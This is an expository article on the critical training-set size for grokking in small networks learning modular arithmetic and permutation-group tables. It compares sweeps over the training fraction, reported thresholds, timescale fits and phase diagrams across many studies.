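# Critical training-set size for grokking on algorithmic tasks

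## The tasks, delayed generalization and the meanings of "critical size"

Grokking is delayed generalization. A neural network fits its training examples early, still does badly on unseen examples through a long stretch of further training, and then begins to get them right without any new data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect, in small networks learning tables of arithmetic.

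A network eventually fills in the rest of the table if it is trained on a large enough share of the entries; otherwise it only memorizes those entries. Researchers call the training-set size that separates these outcomes "critical", but the word covers at least five different quantities.

### Filling in a table

The standard task is addition modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96, and sums wrap around to zero at 97, so 96 + 5 gives 4. The number at which sums wrap around is called the modulus, written p. A table of addition modulo p has p² entries, or 9,409 for p = 97. The experimenter trains the network on a random sample of these entries and holds back the rest as a test set (many papers say "validation set"). Power and colleagues liken filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku.

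The network receives each of the 97 numbers as a separate symbol, with no digits and no place in an order. Each symbol has an embedding, a list of adjustable values that starts out random, so anything the network learns about how 12 relates to 13 has to come from the training entries. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 97 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. Random guessing therefore gets about 1% right. Since only the pattern of the table matters, two tables that look different to a person can be the same task. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying them modulo 97 amounts to adding exponents modulo 96, and Power and colleagues point out that a network cannot distinguish the two.

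Their network had about 400,000 weights besides the embeddings, far more than the table has entries, so it had room to store each example separately. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. Suppose the training set, modulo 5, consists of 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that holds these three facts makes no errors on them, and neither does the rule of addition, but only the rule gives 2 + 4 = 1. The training score is perfect either way, so the experimenter cannot use it to determine which of the two the network has found. The test is fair because the test pairs are the missing entries of the same operation table.

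Researchers usually state the size of the training set as a training fraction, the share of all possible pairs that it contains. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses half of the table for addition modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, use 20%, or 1,882 training pairs, and test on the other 7,527.

A training fraction means little without the total number of examples. Thirty percent is 2,823 pairs when p = 97 and 3,831 when p = 113, so if the threshold were 30% for every modulus, the number of examples needed would grow as p². The total also depends on how pairs are counted and on the operation. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) counts i + j and j + i as one sample, which would leave 4,753 samples for p = 97. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) studies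 division, where the divisor cannot be zero, so p = 97 gives 9,312 pairs.

Sparse parity, a different task, raises the same questions about training-set size. The network receives n bits and must determine whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is even or odd, without being given the positions of those k bits.

### The two accuracy curves

In ordinary learning, a network's training and test accuracy rise more or less together. In grokking, training accuracy climbs to 100% almost at once, while test accuracy stays on a low plateau and then rises steeply. The plateau can be so long that researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic scale. In the run that Manir and Rupa present as the canonical case, the network got every training pair right by step 1,000 but reached 99% on the test pairs only at step 33,000.

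During the plateau that network scored about 20% on the test pairs. Manir and Rupa call this near chance, but chance is 1%. Symmetry is a more likely explanation. Their network first adds the two embeddings together, so it cannot distinguish 12 + 30 from 30 + 12. With a fifth of the table in the training set, about a fifth of the test pairs have their mirror image there, so memorization alone would give a test accuracy of about 20%.

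The length of the delay depends partly on how it is measured. Manir and Rupa subtract the step at which training accuracy reaches 99% from the step at which test accuracy does. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the ratio of the two times. Song and Ye count the epochs (passes through the training set) between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. They record zero, meaning immediate generalization, if validation accuracy reaches its threshold first. They chose the lower threshold for validation because some runs hover just above 98% for many epochs, which they did not want to count as grokking.

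Every experiment also has a limit on training steps. Power and colleagues allowed most runs 100,000 steps, while Manir and Rupa allowed 400,000 to 800,000 and marked a run that had not reached 99% by then as "did not grok". That label covers both runs that would never have generalized and runs that needed a little longer. Using such limits, Liu and colleagues sorted runs into comprehension (prompt generalization), grokking, memorization, and confusion, in which the network fails to fit even its training set.

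### Weight decay and weight norm

Training continues to change the weights even after the model gets every training answer right. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, and the usual loss for this task, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the gap between the right answer's score and the other scores grows. Making the weights larger is an easy way to widen that gap.

Weight decay pulls the other way. It is a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, and in its simplest form it is a penalty added to the loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total as

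loss = cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity ‖θ‖ is the weight norm: square every weight, add up the squares and take the root. Training settles where the push towards confident answers balances the pull towards small weights.

If two solutions both fit the training set perfectly and give equally confident answers, the one with the smaller weight norm has the lower total loss, so weight decay favours it. Weight decay keeps acting after training accuracy reaches 100%, when errors on the training set hardly change the weights. This is one reason why the network may still be changing while the accuracy curves are flat.

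### The Fourier solution

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does addition modulo p. The method resembles adding on a clock face with p evenly spaced numbers, where adding b to a means turning the hand on by b places, and the hand wraps around at p automatically. The network stores each number a as a position on such a clock, using cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets how fast the hand turns. It computes the position of the sum from these values with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. For every candidate answer c it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at 1 when c is the right sum. With p = 113 and k = 1, a wrong answer adjacent to the right one still scores 0.998, so a single clock barely separates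 them. The network therefore runs several clocks at different speeds and adds up their scores. The peaks coincide at the right answer, and the waves largely cancel elsewhere. This network used five of the 56 possible speeds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also describes the method as several circles rotating at different speeds. The method is called the "Fourier solution" after Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks functions up into waves.

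### Kernel regime and feature learning

No clocks exist in the network at the start. Its weights are random, and so are its features, the quantities that its inner layers compute from an input. Training can go in two ways from there, as Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In the kernel regime, or "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the features stay practically as they were. If w₀ stands for the starting weights and x for the input, the output is then approximately

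f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

which is a straight-line function of the change in the weights. Learning comes down to deciding how heavily to count each item in a fixed stock of features. Such a network in effect answers a new question by a weighted vote of its training examples, in which more similar examples count for more. The measure of similarity is the kernel, and it does not change during training. Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights tend to behave in this way.

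The kernel regime is poorly suited to modular addition because its measure of similarity between inputs is fixed before seeing the data. The pairs 12 + 30 and 13 + 29 have the same sum, but when all symbols start out unrelated, such a measure can't systematically rate them as more similar to each other than either is to 50 + 71. It depends only on whether two pairs have a number in common. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) base proofs on this symmetry among the symbols in *Why Do You Grok?*.

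Feature learning is training that changes the features themselves, for instance into the waves of the Fourier solution. Kumar et al. and Mohamadi et al. both propose that grokking occurs when a network first fits its training set in the kernel regime and only later begins to learn features.

### What "critical" can mean

In its most direct sense, the critical size is an observed threshold, the smallest training set at which networks generalize when networks trained on sets of different sizes are all stopped after the same number of steps. Power and colleagues meant this when they wrote of a minimal dataset size within a given optimization budget. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it as the smallest number of examples at which a model fits its training set and its average test accuracy reaches a chosen level.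 An observed threshold depends on the whole set-up, including the optimizer, the accuracy level, the number of random repeats that have to succeed and the step limit. A longer step limit can lower the threshold but not raise it.

Critical size can also mean the number of examples needed to determine the rule, however long training takes. If 41 appears in no training pair, no amount of training will show the network where 41 belongs. Liu and colleagues define the critical size as the least data that can determine a suitable arrangement of the embeddings. That amount depends on what the learner already assumes. Someone who knew that the table was addition modulo 97 with the names scrambled could reconstruct all of it from any complete row of 97 entries except the row for zero. A network starts with no such knowledge, so any claim that a training set "determines" the rule depends on an assumption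 about which solutions the network would otherwise consider.

Varma and colleagues distinguish circuits that memorize from circuits that generalize, where a circuit is a mechanism inside the network that maps inputs to answers. A memorizing circuit needs more weight norm for nearly every example it has to store. A generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so the weight norm it needs stays the same. The crossover size, D_crit, is the training-set size at which the two circuits need equal weight norm to give equally confident answers. Weight decay favours memorizing below D_crit and generalizing above it. The definition does not cover how long training takes to build the generalizing circuit.

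"Critical size" can also refer to a bound proved by a theorem. An upper bound is a number of random examples above which any network of a certain kind that fits them will generalize. A lower bound is a number below which methods of a certain kind must fail. Mohamadi and colleagues prove lower bounds for methods in the kernel regime and upper bounds for two-layer networks whose largest weight stays small. These bounds usually leave a constant factor open, so they describe how the required number of examples grows with p but seldom give a usable number for p = 97.

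Finally, physicists mean something stricter by a phase transition than a steep curve. Water turns to vapour abruptly because it consists of an enormous number of molecules, and Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare this to the way many smooth functions can add up to one with a jump. In a finite system the jump is always somewhat rounded, so a critical size in this sense exists only in the limit where a specified measure of the system grows without bound. In one of their models, Rubin and colleagues let the width of the network and the number of its inputs grow together. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, keep the network fixed and increase the modulus. They object to inferring a transition from steep curves at a single size, because a change may stay rounded however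 large the system becomes. Physicists call that a smooth crossover, which is unrelated to the crossover size of Varma and colleagues. Accuracy can also mislead, because an answer counts as correct only once its score exceeds all the others, so accuracy can jump while the scores change gradually.

These five quantities need not agree. A training set may determine the rule even though memorizing it takes less weight norm than generalizing. Generalizing may take less norm but need more steps than the experimenter allows, which puts the observed threshold above the crossover size. A theorem may require many more examples than networks need in practice, and a threshold may look sharp at p = 97 even if there is no phase transition. The meanings are easy to confuse. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adopts D_crit from Varma and colleagues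 but locates it using the final validation accuracy of training runs, which gives an observed threshold.

People often confuse all of these with another quantity, the size at which the delay disappears. With enough examples, the test curve rises together with the training curve, and the network generalizes without grokking. Zhu and colleagues divide training sets into insufficient, sufficient and surplus ones, with grokking only in the sufficient range, and Kumar and colleagues speak of a "goldilocks" size. Grokking thus has a lower limit, where generalization begins, and an upper limit, where the delay ends. When Manir and Rupa call their 20% fraction "critical for inducing the memorization phase", they mean the upper limit, since their networks would generalize at once with larger fractions. Saying that a network does not grok at some training-set size can therefore mean either that it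 never generalizes or that it generalizes without delay.

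## Sweeps over the training fraction

The direct way to find an observed threshold is a sweep, which means training the same network on different fractions of the table. Most experimenters repeat each fraction with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, because the starting weights are random and the choice of training pairs usually is too.

### The founding experiment

Power and colleagues ran the first such sweeps. They trained a very small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on nine formulas modulo 97, including addition, division and polynomials such as x² + y². They also trained it on products in S5, the group of all 120 permutations (reorderings) of five objects. The product of two permutations is the result of doing one after the other, and their order matters. The full table of products has 120² = 14,400 entries.

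Most sweeps stopped at 100,000 steps and averaged three seeds. To measure how long generalization takes, Power and colleagues raised the limit to 500,000 steps and used seven seeds. Their best-known run, division modulo 97 trained on 50% of the table (4,656 pairs), lasted a million steps, with weight decay turned off to bring out the delay. The network fitted its training pairs within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and approached full validation accuracy only near step 1,000,000. If the run had stopped at 100,000 steps, it would have counted as pure memorization.

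Within a certain range, shrinking the training set lengthened the time to generalize but left the final accuracy at 100%. For S5, with 25–30% of the table in the training set (3,600 to 4,320 pairs), removing another 1% of the table, or 144 pairs, added 40–50% to the median time to generalize. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank. Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential increase in the time to generalize on every task their networks generalized on.

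### Which tables need less data

Operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y and x² + y², tended to need less data than closely related operations where order matters, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspect that this depends partly on the architecture, because a transformer can easily learn to ignore which number came first. A network that does so can infer the entry for (y, x) from the entry for (x, y), so a random 30% of the table covers about 51% of the unordered pairs (1 − 0.7²).

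Symmetry alone does not guarantee generalization, though. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, for up to 200,000 steps. Addition generalized after about 2,900 steps and a² + b² after about 1,900, but a² + ab + b², which is also symmetric, never did, and neither did a³ + ab.

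Power and colleagues had already tested a harder task, the polynomial x³ + xy² + y. Their network did not generalize within 100,000 steps at any training fraction up to 95% (8,939 training pairs, with 470 held out). They concluded that the data were effectively random to such a network.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) offers a likely reason. Its networks generalized on polynomials of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where g₁ and g₂ relabel the two inputs and h relabels their sum. The network starts with no information about what the symbols represent, so a task of this form is still essentially addition. The networks reached 100% test accuracy on (4x + y²)³ modulo 97, but only 2.27% after the addition of a single term, xy, which breaks this form. Test accuracy was still 72% on a different polynomial modified in the same way.

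Xu's results fit this pattern. Addition, subtraction and a² + b² already have the form, and multiplication of nonzero numbers has it because it amounts to adding exponents. There is no obvious way to rewrite the two operations that failed in this form. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that models generalize on ab + a + b despite its product term. This expression equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, which is multiplication with new labels. Power and colleagues also got generalization on a mixed table that uses x/y for odd y and x − y for even y. Each half of that table has the form, although the table as a whole does not.

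A critical training fraction therefore means little unless the operation is named. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) likewise describes the minimal amount of data as dependent on the task.

### The comparison of training methods

The threshold also depends on the training method, even when the table stays the same. Power and colleagues compared nine variants of their optimizer on S5, with 100,000 training steps. They varied the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), added noise to the weights or to their updates, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, and applied weight decay. Every variant fitted the training set within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so the variants differed only in how they generalized.

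Weight decay had by far the largest effect, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most of the other variants. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, but less. Power and colleagues took this to mean that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Some noise also helped, and the learning rate had to lie within a range of about a factor of ten. Weight decay is not necessary, since some networks generalized without decay or noise when the training fraction was high.

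### How quickly the time grows

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried to turn the link between data and time into a formula. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers, with two hidden layers. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Kataria trained 384 configurations for up to 150,000 steps, with one seed each, and recorded the step T at which test accuracy passed 95%. The best fit was

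T ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64

where H is the width of the network, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the training fraction cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width saves only about 17%. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in log T. The exponent for D is fairly stable: it is −1.95 for addition alone and −2.12 for division alone, and it stays between −1.88 and −2.15 when the required accuracy varies from 99% down to 85%.

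Time rises much less steeply under this law than it does for S5. Going from 30% to 25% of the table removes five steps of 1%, which increases the time by a factor of between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 at the S5 rate, but only (30/25)^2.04 ≈ 1.45 under the power law. A power law would need an exponent of about −9 to −11 to match S5 over this range.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks, networks and ranges. Kataria used training fractions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.97, none as low as 25%, so the factor of 1.45 is an extrapolation. The upper fractions probably also flatten the curve, since a single exponent fitted across the whole range averages its steep and flat ends. In a sweep on addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer, Nanda and colleagues found that networks generalized immediately when trained on 60% of the table or more. Once the delay is gone, T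 can hardly fall below the time it takes to fit the training set. Zhu and colleagues saw this floor on modular addition, where the time to generalize fell from about 3,500 steps at their critical size to about 500, the time needed to memorize.

Excluding runs that did not generalize can also bias the fit. Of Kataria's 384 runs, 28 diverged and 59 did not generalize within the limit, and the fit uses only the other 297. The 59 missing runs are the slowest. If they are concentrated at small training fractions, the remaining runs there look faster than the true average, and the fitted law is too shallow. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which keeps these runs and counts each as taking more than 150,000 steps. Its coefficients have the same signs as in the first fit, which supports the direction of the effect but does not confirm the value of 2.04.

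Independent data agree with Kataria's exponent in one case. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 197 with five seeds. The networks generalized at around step 15,000–20,000 with 30% of the table (11,643 pairs), and at around step 35,000–45,000 with 20% (7,762 pairs). The midpoints differ by a factor of 2.3, which matches Kataria's exponent. The S5 rate would have given a factor of at least 29.

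An exponential can also fit such data. Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen (2025), in *Predator-Prey Model*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 139 and found that the logarithm of the grokking time fell linearly as the training set grew, though they averaged only three runs per point. Exponentials and power laws look similar over a short range, so none of these sweeps shows which is correct.

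### Kataria's weight-decay boundary

Kataria also reports a sharp boundary in weight decay (λ). Nearly all configurations generalized at λ = 1.0 or above, but fewer than 60% did at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below about λ = 1.0, and writes that generalization is suppressed there no matter how long training lasts.

The evidence does not support such a strong reading. Many of Kataria's runs generalized at λ = 0.1, and so did the networks of Tang and colleagues, who used that value throughout. Manir and Rupa trained transformers at λ = 0.1 on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, and all three seeds generalized after a mean delay of about 203,000 steps, which is longer than Kataria's limit of 150,000. The boundary may therefore mark where the delay exceeds the limit. Kataria's fit also shows that more data reduces the benefit of weight decay, so the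 boundary should shift with the training fraction.

### Reported thresholds

Most experimenters try only a handful of training fractions, so their results bracket the threshold without locating it precisely. For example, *Exploring Grokking* (2024) reports that a transformer trained on addition modulo 97 failed at 15% and reached full validation accuracy at 30% after 9,100 steps. *Less is More* (2025) covers seven fractions from 10% to 50% for addition modulo 197, and only the runs at 10% and 15% failed. The table below collects these brackets.

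| Source | Task | Network | Step limit | Outcome by training fraction (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | product in S5 | two-layer transformer | 500,000 | generalizes at 25–30% (3,600–4,320) |
| Power and colleagues | x³ + xy² + y mod 97 | two-layer transformer | 100,000 | fails at every fraction up to 95% (8,939) |
| Nanda and colleagues | addition mod 113 | one-layer transformer | 40,000 | fails at 20% (2,554), generalizes at 30% (3,831) |
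| *Exploring Grokking* | addition mod 97 | transformer | — | fails at 15% (1,411), generalizes at 30% (2,823) |
| *Less is More* | addition mod 197 | transformer | 60,000 | fails at 15% (5,821), generalizes at 20% (7,762) |
| Tang and colleagues | addition mod 197 | two-layer transformer | 60,000 | generalizes at 20% (7,762), the smallest tried |
| Xu | a² + ab + b² mod 97 | two-layer transformer | 200,000 | fails at 50% (about 4,700) |
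| Kataria | addition mod 113, division mod 97 | MLP, two hidden layers | 150,000 | 30% (3,831 and 2,794) the smallest tried; 297 of 356 completed runs generalize across all fractions |
| Manir and Rupa | addition mod 97 | MLP, depth 2, width 256 | 400,000 | 20% (1,882): 4 of 5 seeds |
| Manir and Rupa | addition mod 97 | MLP, depth 4, width 256 | 400,000 | 20% (1,882): 0 of 5 seeds |
| Manir and Rupa | addition mod 97 | MLP, depth 4, width 512 | 600,000 | 20% (1,882): 5 of 5 seeds |
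| Manir and Rupa | addition mod 97 | residual MLP, depth 8, width 512 | 400,000 | 20% (1,882): 3 of 5 seeds |
| Manir and Rupa | addition mod 97 | one-layer transformer | 600,000 | 20% (1,882): 5 of 5 seeds |

Manir and Rupa kept the training fraction fixed, but whether their networks succeeded still depended on other settings. They say in their abstract that depth-4 MLPs consistently fail, but this is true only of the version with width 256. A wider version with lighter weight decay and a higher learning rate succeeded with every seed. The narrow version did not even fit its training set, as no seed reached 99% training accuracy. Manir and Rupa first attribute this failure to entrenched memorization, but later to weight decay that was too strong for the network to memorize anything. The later explanation fits their data better. Liu and colleagues would call this outcome confusion, so it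 is not evidence that 1,882 training pairs are too few.

Manir and Rupa's sweep over weight decay shows the same for the wide MLP. With λ = 0.00001, all three seeds memorized the training set and none generalized within 400,000 steps. With λ = 0.00005, one of three generalized, after a delay of 388,000 steps. With λ = 0.001, all three generalized after about 25,000 steps, and with λ = 0.002, none could fit the training set. The same 1,882 pairs thus appear to lie below, near or well above the threshold, depending on the weight decay. Manir and Rupa used one fixed sample of pairs throughout, so the differences between seeds come from the training runs, not from the choice of pairs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) examines variation between seeds in a network of only 12,000 parameters.

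The entries at 20% also seem to disagree. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization at that fraction after 40,000 passes through the training set, while all five of Manir and Rupa's transformers generalized. But those five needed 32,000, 36,000, 46,000, 76,000 and 80,000 steps, and each step was one full pass. With a limit of 40,000, three of the five would have counted as failures. The step limit could explain the whole disagreement, although the moduli and network sizes also differ. For the same reason, a round threshold applies only to the set-up it came from. One example is the 25% in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), which tries to use transfer to help networks trained on smaller fractions. Varma and colleagues looked for partial generalization with as few as 1,500 to 2,050 examples.

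### What a step limit can show

If a run generalizes, its training set was large enough for that network, but a run that fails might have generalized with more training steps.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* how a fixed step limit can mislead. They trained MLPs on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59 (1,392 pairs) and held the weight norm 30% above the level at which the network normally generalizes. At their standard learning rate, no run had generalized by step 20,000, and in an earlier report they had concluded from this that a high norm prevents generalization. By step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 seeds had generalized, and with 160,000 steps every seed did. They varied the norm, not the training fraction, but any sweep with a fixed step limit can lead to the same mistake.

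Whether a threshold exists apart from the step limit depends on how the time grows as the training set shrinks. If the time follows a power law or an exponential, it stays finite at every positive size, and the observed threshold is the size at which the time reaches the limit. Raising the limit then keeps lowering the threshold. Ten times as many steps would lower it by about six or seven percentage points (800 to 1,000 pairs) at the S5 rate, and from 30% to below 10% under Kataria's law. If the time instead becomes infinite at some positive size, raising the limit brings the observed threshold closer to that size but never below it.

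The published sweeps are not enough to distinguish these cases. If the time for S5 grew as (f − 17)^−4, where f is the training fraction in percent, it would become infinite at 17%, and going from 30% to 25% would multiply it by (13/8)⁴ ≈ 7.0. That is within the range of 5.4 to 7.6 from the S5 figures, but an exponential with no critical size fits those figures equally well.

Neither of the fitted laws can hold for arbitrarily small training sets, because a network cannot learn to represent numbers it never sees as inputs, and ten training pairs contain at most 20 of the 97. It is not known whether the time to generalize becomes infinite near the observed thresholds or only at much smaller sizes. Divergence at a finite boundary is possible in principle. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives an exact formula for the delay in a simple classifier,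 and the delay goes to infinity as the average of the training sample approaches the edge of the gap between the two classes. Looking for such a boundary in modular addition would require repeating one sweep with limits of, say, 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁷ steps and checking whether the threshold stops moving.

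## Phase diagrams of training outcomes

To make a phase diagram, researchers vary two training settings, train a network at every combination and colour each combination by its outcome. The name comes from the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or vapour. If training-set size is one of the axes, the critical size appears as a border whose position depends on the other setting. The name does not imply a phase transition in the physicist's sense, since any rule that sorts runs into classes will produce borders.

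### The four outcomes

Liu and colleagues sort runs with three yes-or-no criteria.

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Test follows training by less than 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
| Grokking | yes | yes | no |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Comprehension, grokking and memorization differ only in the length of the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing. The delay is under 1,000 steps in comprehension, longer in grokking, and too long to end within the step limit in memorization. If the delay changes gradually across a phase diagram, a path from comprehension to memorization must pass through grokking, provided the network fits its training set all along the path. Grokking's position between the other two therefore follows partly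 from the definitions, but the width of the grokking band has to be measured experimentally.

### The maps of Liu and colleagues

Their simplest task is ordinary, non-modular addition of the numbers 0 to 9. Of the 55 unordered pairs, 45 are used for training and 10 for testing, so exceeding 90% test accuracy means getting all ten right. Each number's embedding is a single trainable value. The network is hard-coded to add the two embeddings, and a decoder (an MLP with two hidden layers) turns the sum into an answer. A second task uses S3, the group of the six permutations of three objects, with 24 products for training and 12 for testing. In this task, each embedding is a 3 × 3 matrix, and the network multiplies the two matrices.

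The first phase diagram for addition plots the decoder's learning rate against that of the embeddings. The network memorizes when the decoder learns fast and the embeddings learn slowly, because the decoder learns to translate sums of disordered embeddings before the embeddings become ordered. With a slow decoder and fast embeddings, the network generalizes late because the decoder takes so long to learn. Comprehension requires the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

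Three more phase diagrams, two for addition and one for S3, show the effect of varying the decoder's learning rate and weight decay while the embeddings' learning rate stays fixed. Weight decay increases downwards in these plots. When the decoder's learning rate is high, training ends in memorization if weight decay is weak and in confusion if it is strong. Comprehension lies towards lower decoder learning rates, and grokking forms a band between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues conclude that grokking looks like a symptom of badly tuned hyperparameters.

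Liu and colleagues then mapped the training outcomes of a transformer on addition modulo 53, again varying the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Some weight decay made the transformer generalize considerably faster, which it had not done for the toy model. They suspect the difference comes from the size of the embeddings. The transformer represents each number with 256 values and the toy model with one, so the transformer can fit the training set in many more ways that leave the embeddings unordered, and weight decay would steer it away from the complicated ones. They did not test this explanation. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps, which eliminated grokking.

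These maps vary learning rates and weight decay but keep the split between training and test pairs fixed, so none has training-set size as an axis. The additional maps in the article's appendix vary the batch size, the initial spread of the embeddings and the weight decay on the embeddings, also with 45 training pairs. Later papers sometimes describe the maps as having a training-size axis, perhaps because the same article also contains a theory of the critical training fraction. The maps show that the same 45 pairs can lead to any of the four outcomes.

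### Data size against weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) mapped training outcomes against training-set size and weight norm. For each combination, they trained a network and rescaled its weights to the chosen norm after every step. At a given training-set size, the plot of training loss against norm is L-shaped, with high loss when the weights are too small to fit the examples and loss close to zero at larger norms. The plot of test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum around some norm w_c.

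A network that starts well above w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. It then stays there unless something shrinks its weights. If only weight decay of strength γ does so, the norm falls as w(t) ≈ w₀·exp(−γt), and the network reaches w_c after

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found this relation over roughly two orders of magnitude in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 (3,831 pairs). Kataria's fit gave a weaker dependence, with an exponent of −0.64 instead of −1.

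More data widens the range of weight norms with a low test loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the region of low test error is shaped like a thumb, and its tip marks the smallest training set with which the network generalizes at even one norm. For the transformer on addition modulo 113, this method gives a critical training fraction of about 25% (3,192 pairs). Nanda and colleagues saw the same architecture fail at 20% and succeed at 30%. Fixing the norm removes the wait for weight decay to shrink the weights, so a long delay is a less likely explanation for failure here than in an ordinary sweep.

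Another map suggests a reason for the failure. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark returned to the toy addition task and set the embeddings to mixtures of a random arrangement and a perfectly ordered one. They then trained only the decoder and recorded the training loss for each mixture and norm. With 45 or 55 training examples, the edge of the low-loss region leads to the ordered arrangement, and a network that drifts along this edge eventually generalizes. With 25 or 35, the edge leads elsewhere, and they conclude that no amount of training would help. If so, the time to generalize becomes infinite below some positive training-set size, which the published sweeps do not rule out. However, the map covers only one line between disorder and order. A real network can rearrange its embeddings in many other directions, some of which may still lead to the ordered arrangement.

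### Training fraction against wrong labels

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer MLPs on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. Their phase diagrams have the training fraction on one axis and the share of wrong labels on the other, with a separate diagram for each strength of weight decay or dropout. Because the random answers follow no rule, a network can reproduce them only by memorizing them. Accuracy on the corrupted examples therefore measures memorization, and test accuracy measures generalization.

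When some training labels were corrupted, networks trained without regularization often learned the rule and also memorized the wrong answers, an outcome that Doshi and colleagues call coexistence. With weight decay, some networks instead gave the true sums for the corrupted pairs. For example, with half of the table in the training set (about 4,700 pairs for p = 97) and 35% of the training labels corrupted, training accuracy levelled off near 65% while test accuracy reached 100%. Doshi and colleagues call this full inversion, because test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. It does not fit any of the four outcomes defined by Liu and colleagues, whose criteria do not cover networks that reach high test accuracy without fitting their training set.

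Separate groups of neurons appear to handle memorization and generalization. Doshi and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely their weights resemble the waves of the Fourier solution, then removed them one at a time. Removing the least wave-like neurons first lowered accuracy on the corrupted examples but kept test accuracy high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

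On these maps, networks memorize without generalizing at very small training fractions, very high corruption, or a combination of the two. Larger training sets tolerate more corruption because they contain more correct examples. When half of the table is used for training and 35% of its labels are corrupted, about 3,060 correct pairs remain, about a third of the whole table. More weight decay or dropout lets networks generalize despite more corruption, up to a point. Under very high weight decay, the networks generalized and then lost the ability as their weights shrank towards zero, which Doshi and colleagues call forgetting. Under very high dropout, they ended in confusion, with too little working capacity to memorize the corrupted labels.

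### Two sets of maps from 2026

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) produced a much finer map in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. They trained 7,560 small MLPs on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay, for 24,000 steps each. Every run had the same starting weights and the same 368 training pairs, 70% of the table. The map therefore has no noise from random seeds, but it describes only one training set.

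In experiments by Pracher and colleagues, memorization occurs when learning rate and weight decay are both low, and raising either one leads to grokking. Still stronger weight decay leads to forgetting, defined here as training accuracy that passes 90% but ends below it. In one such run, it peaked at 94.8% and finished at 20.4%. Very high learning rates prevent fitting altogether. Doshi and colleagues had reported forgetting only with adaptive optimizers and with activation functions that grow faster than linearly. Pracher and colleagues used neither, so either forgetting does not require those conditions or the two groups used the same name for different failures.

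Their theory predicts where memorization gives way to grokking. After the network has fitted its training set, weight decay leaves a small error in its outputs, and this error slowly drives feature learning. The process advances with every step in proportion to the learning rate η times the weight decay λ. A run with a limit of T steps therefore generalizes in time only if η exceeds

η* = C / (λT)

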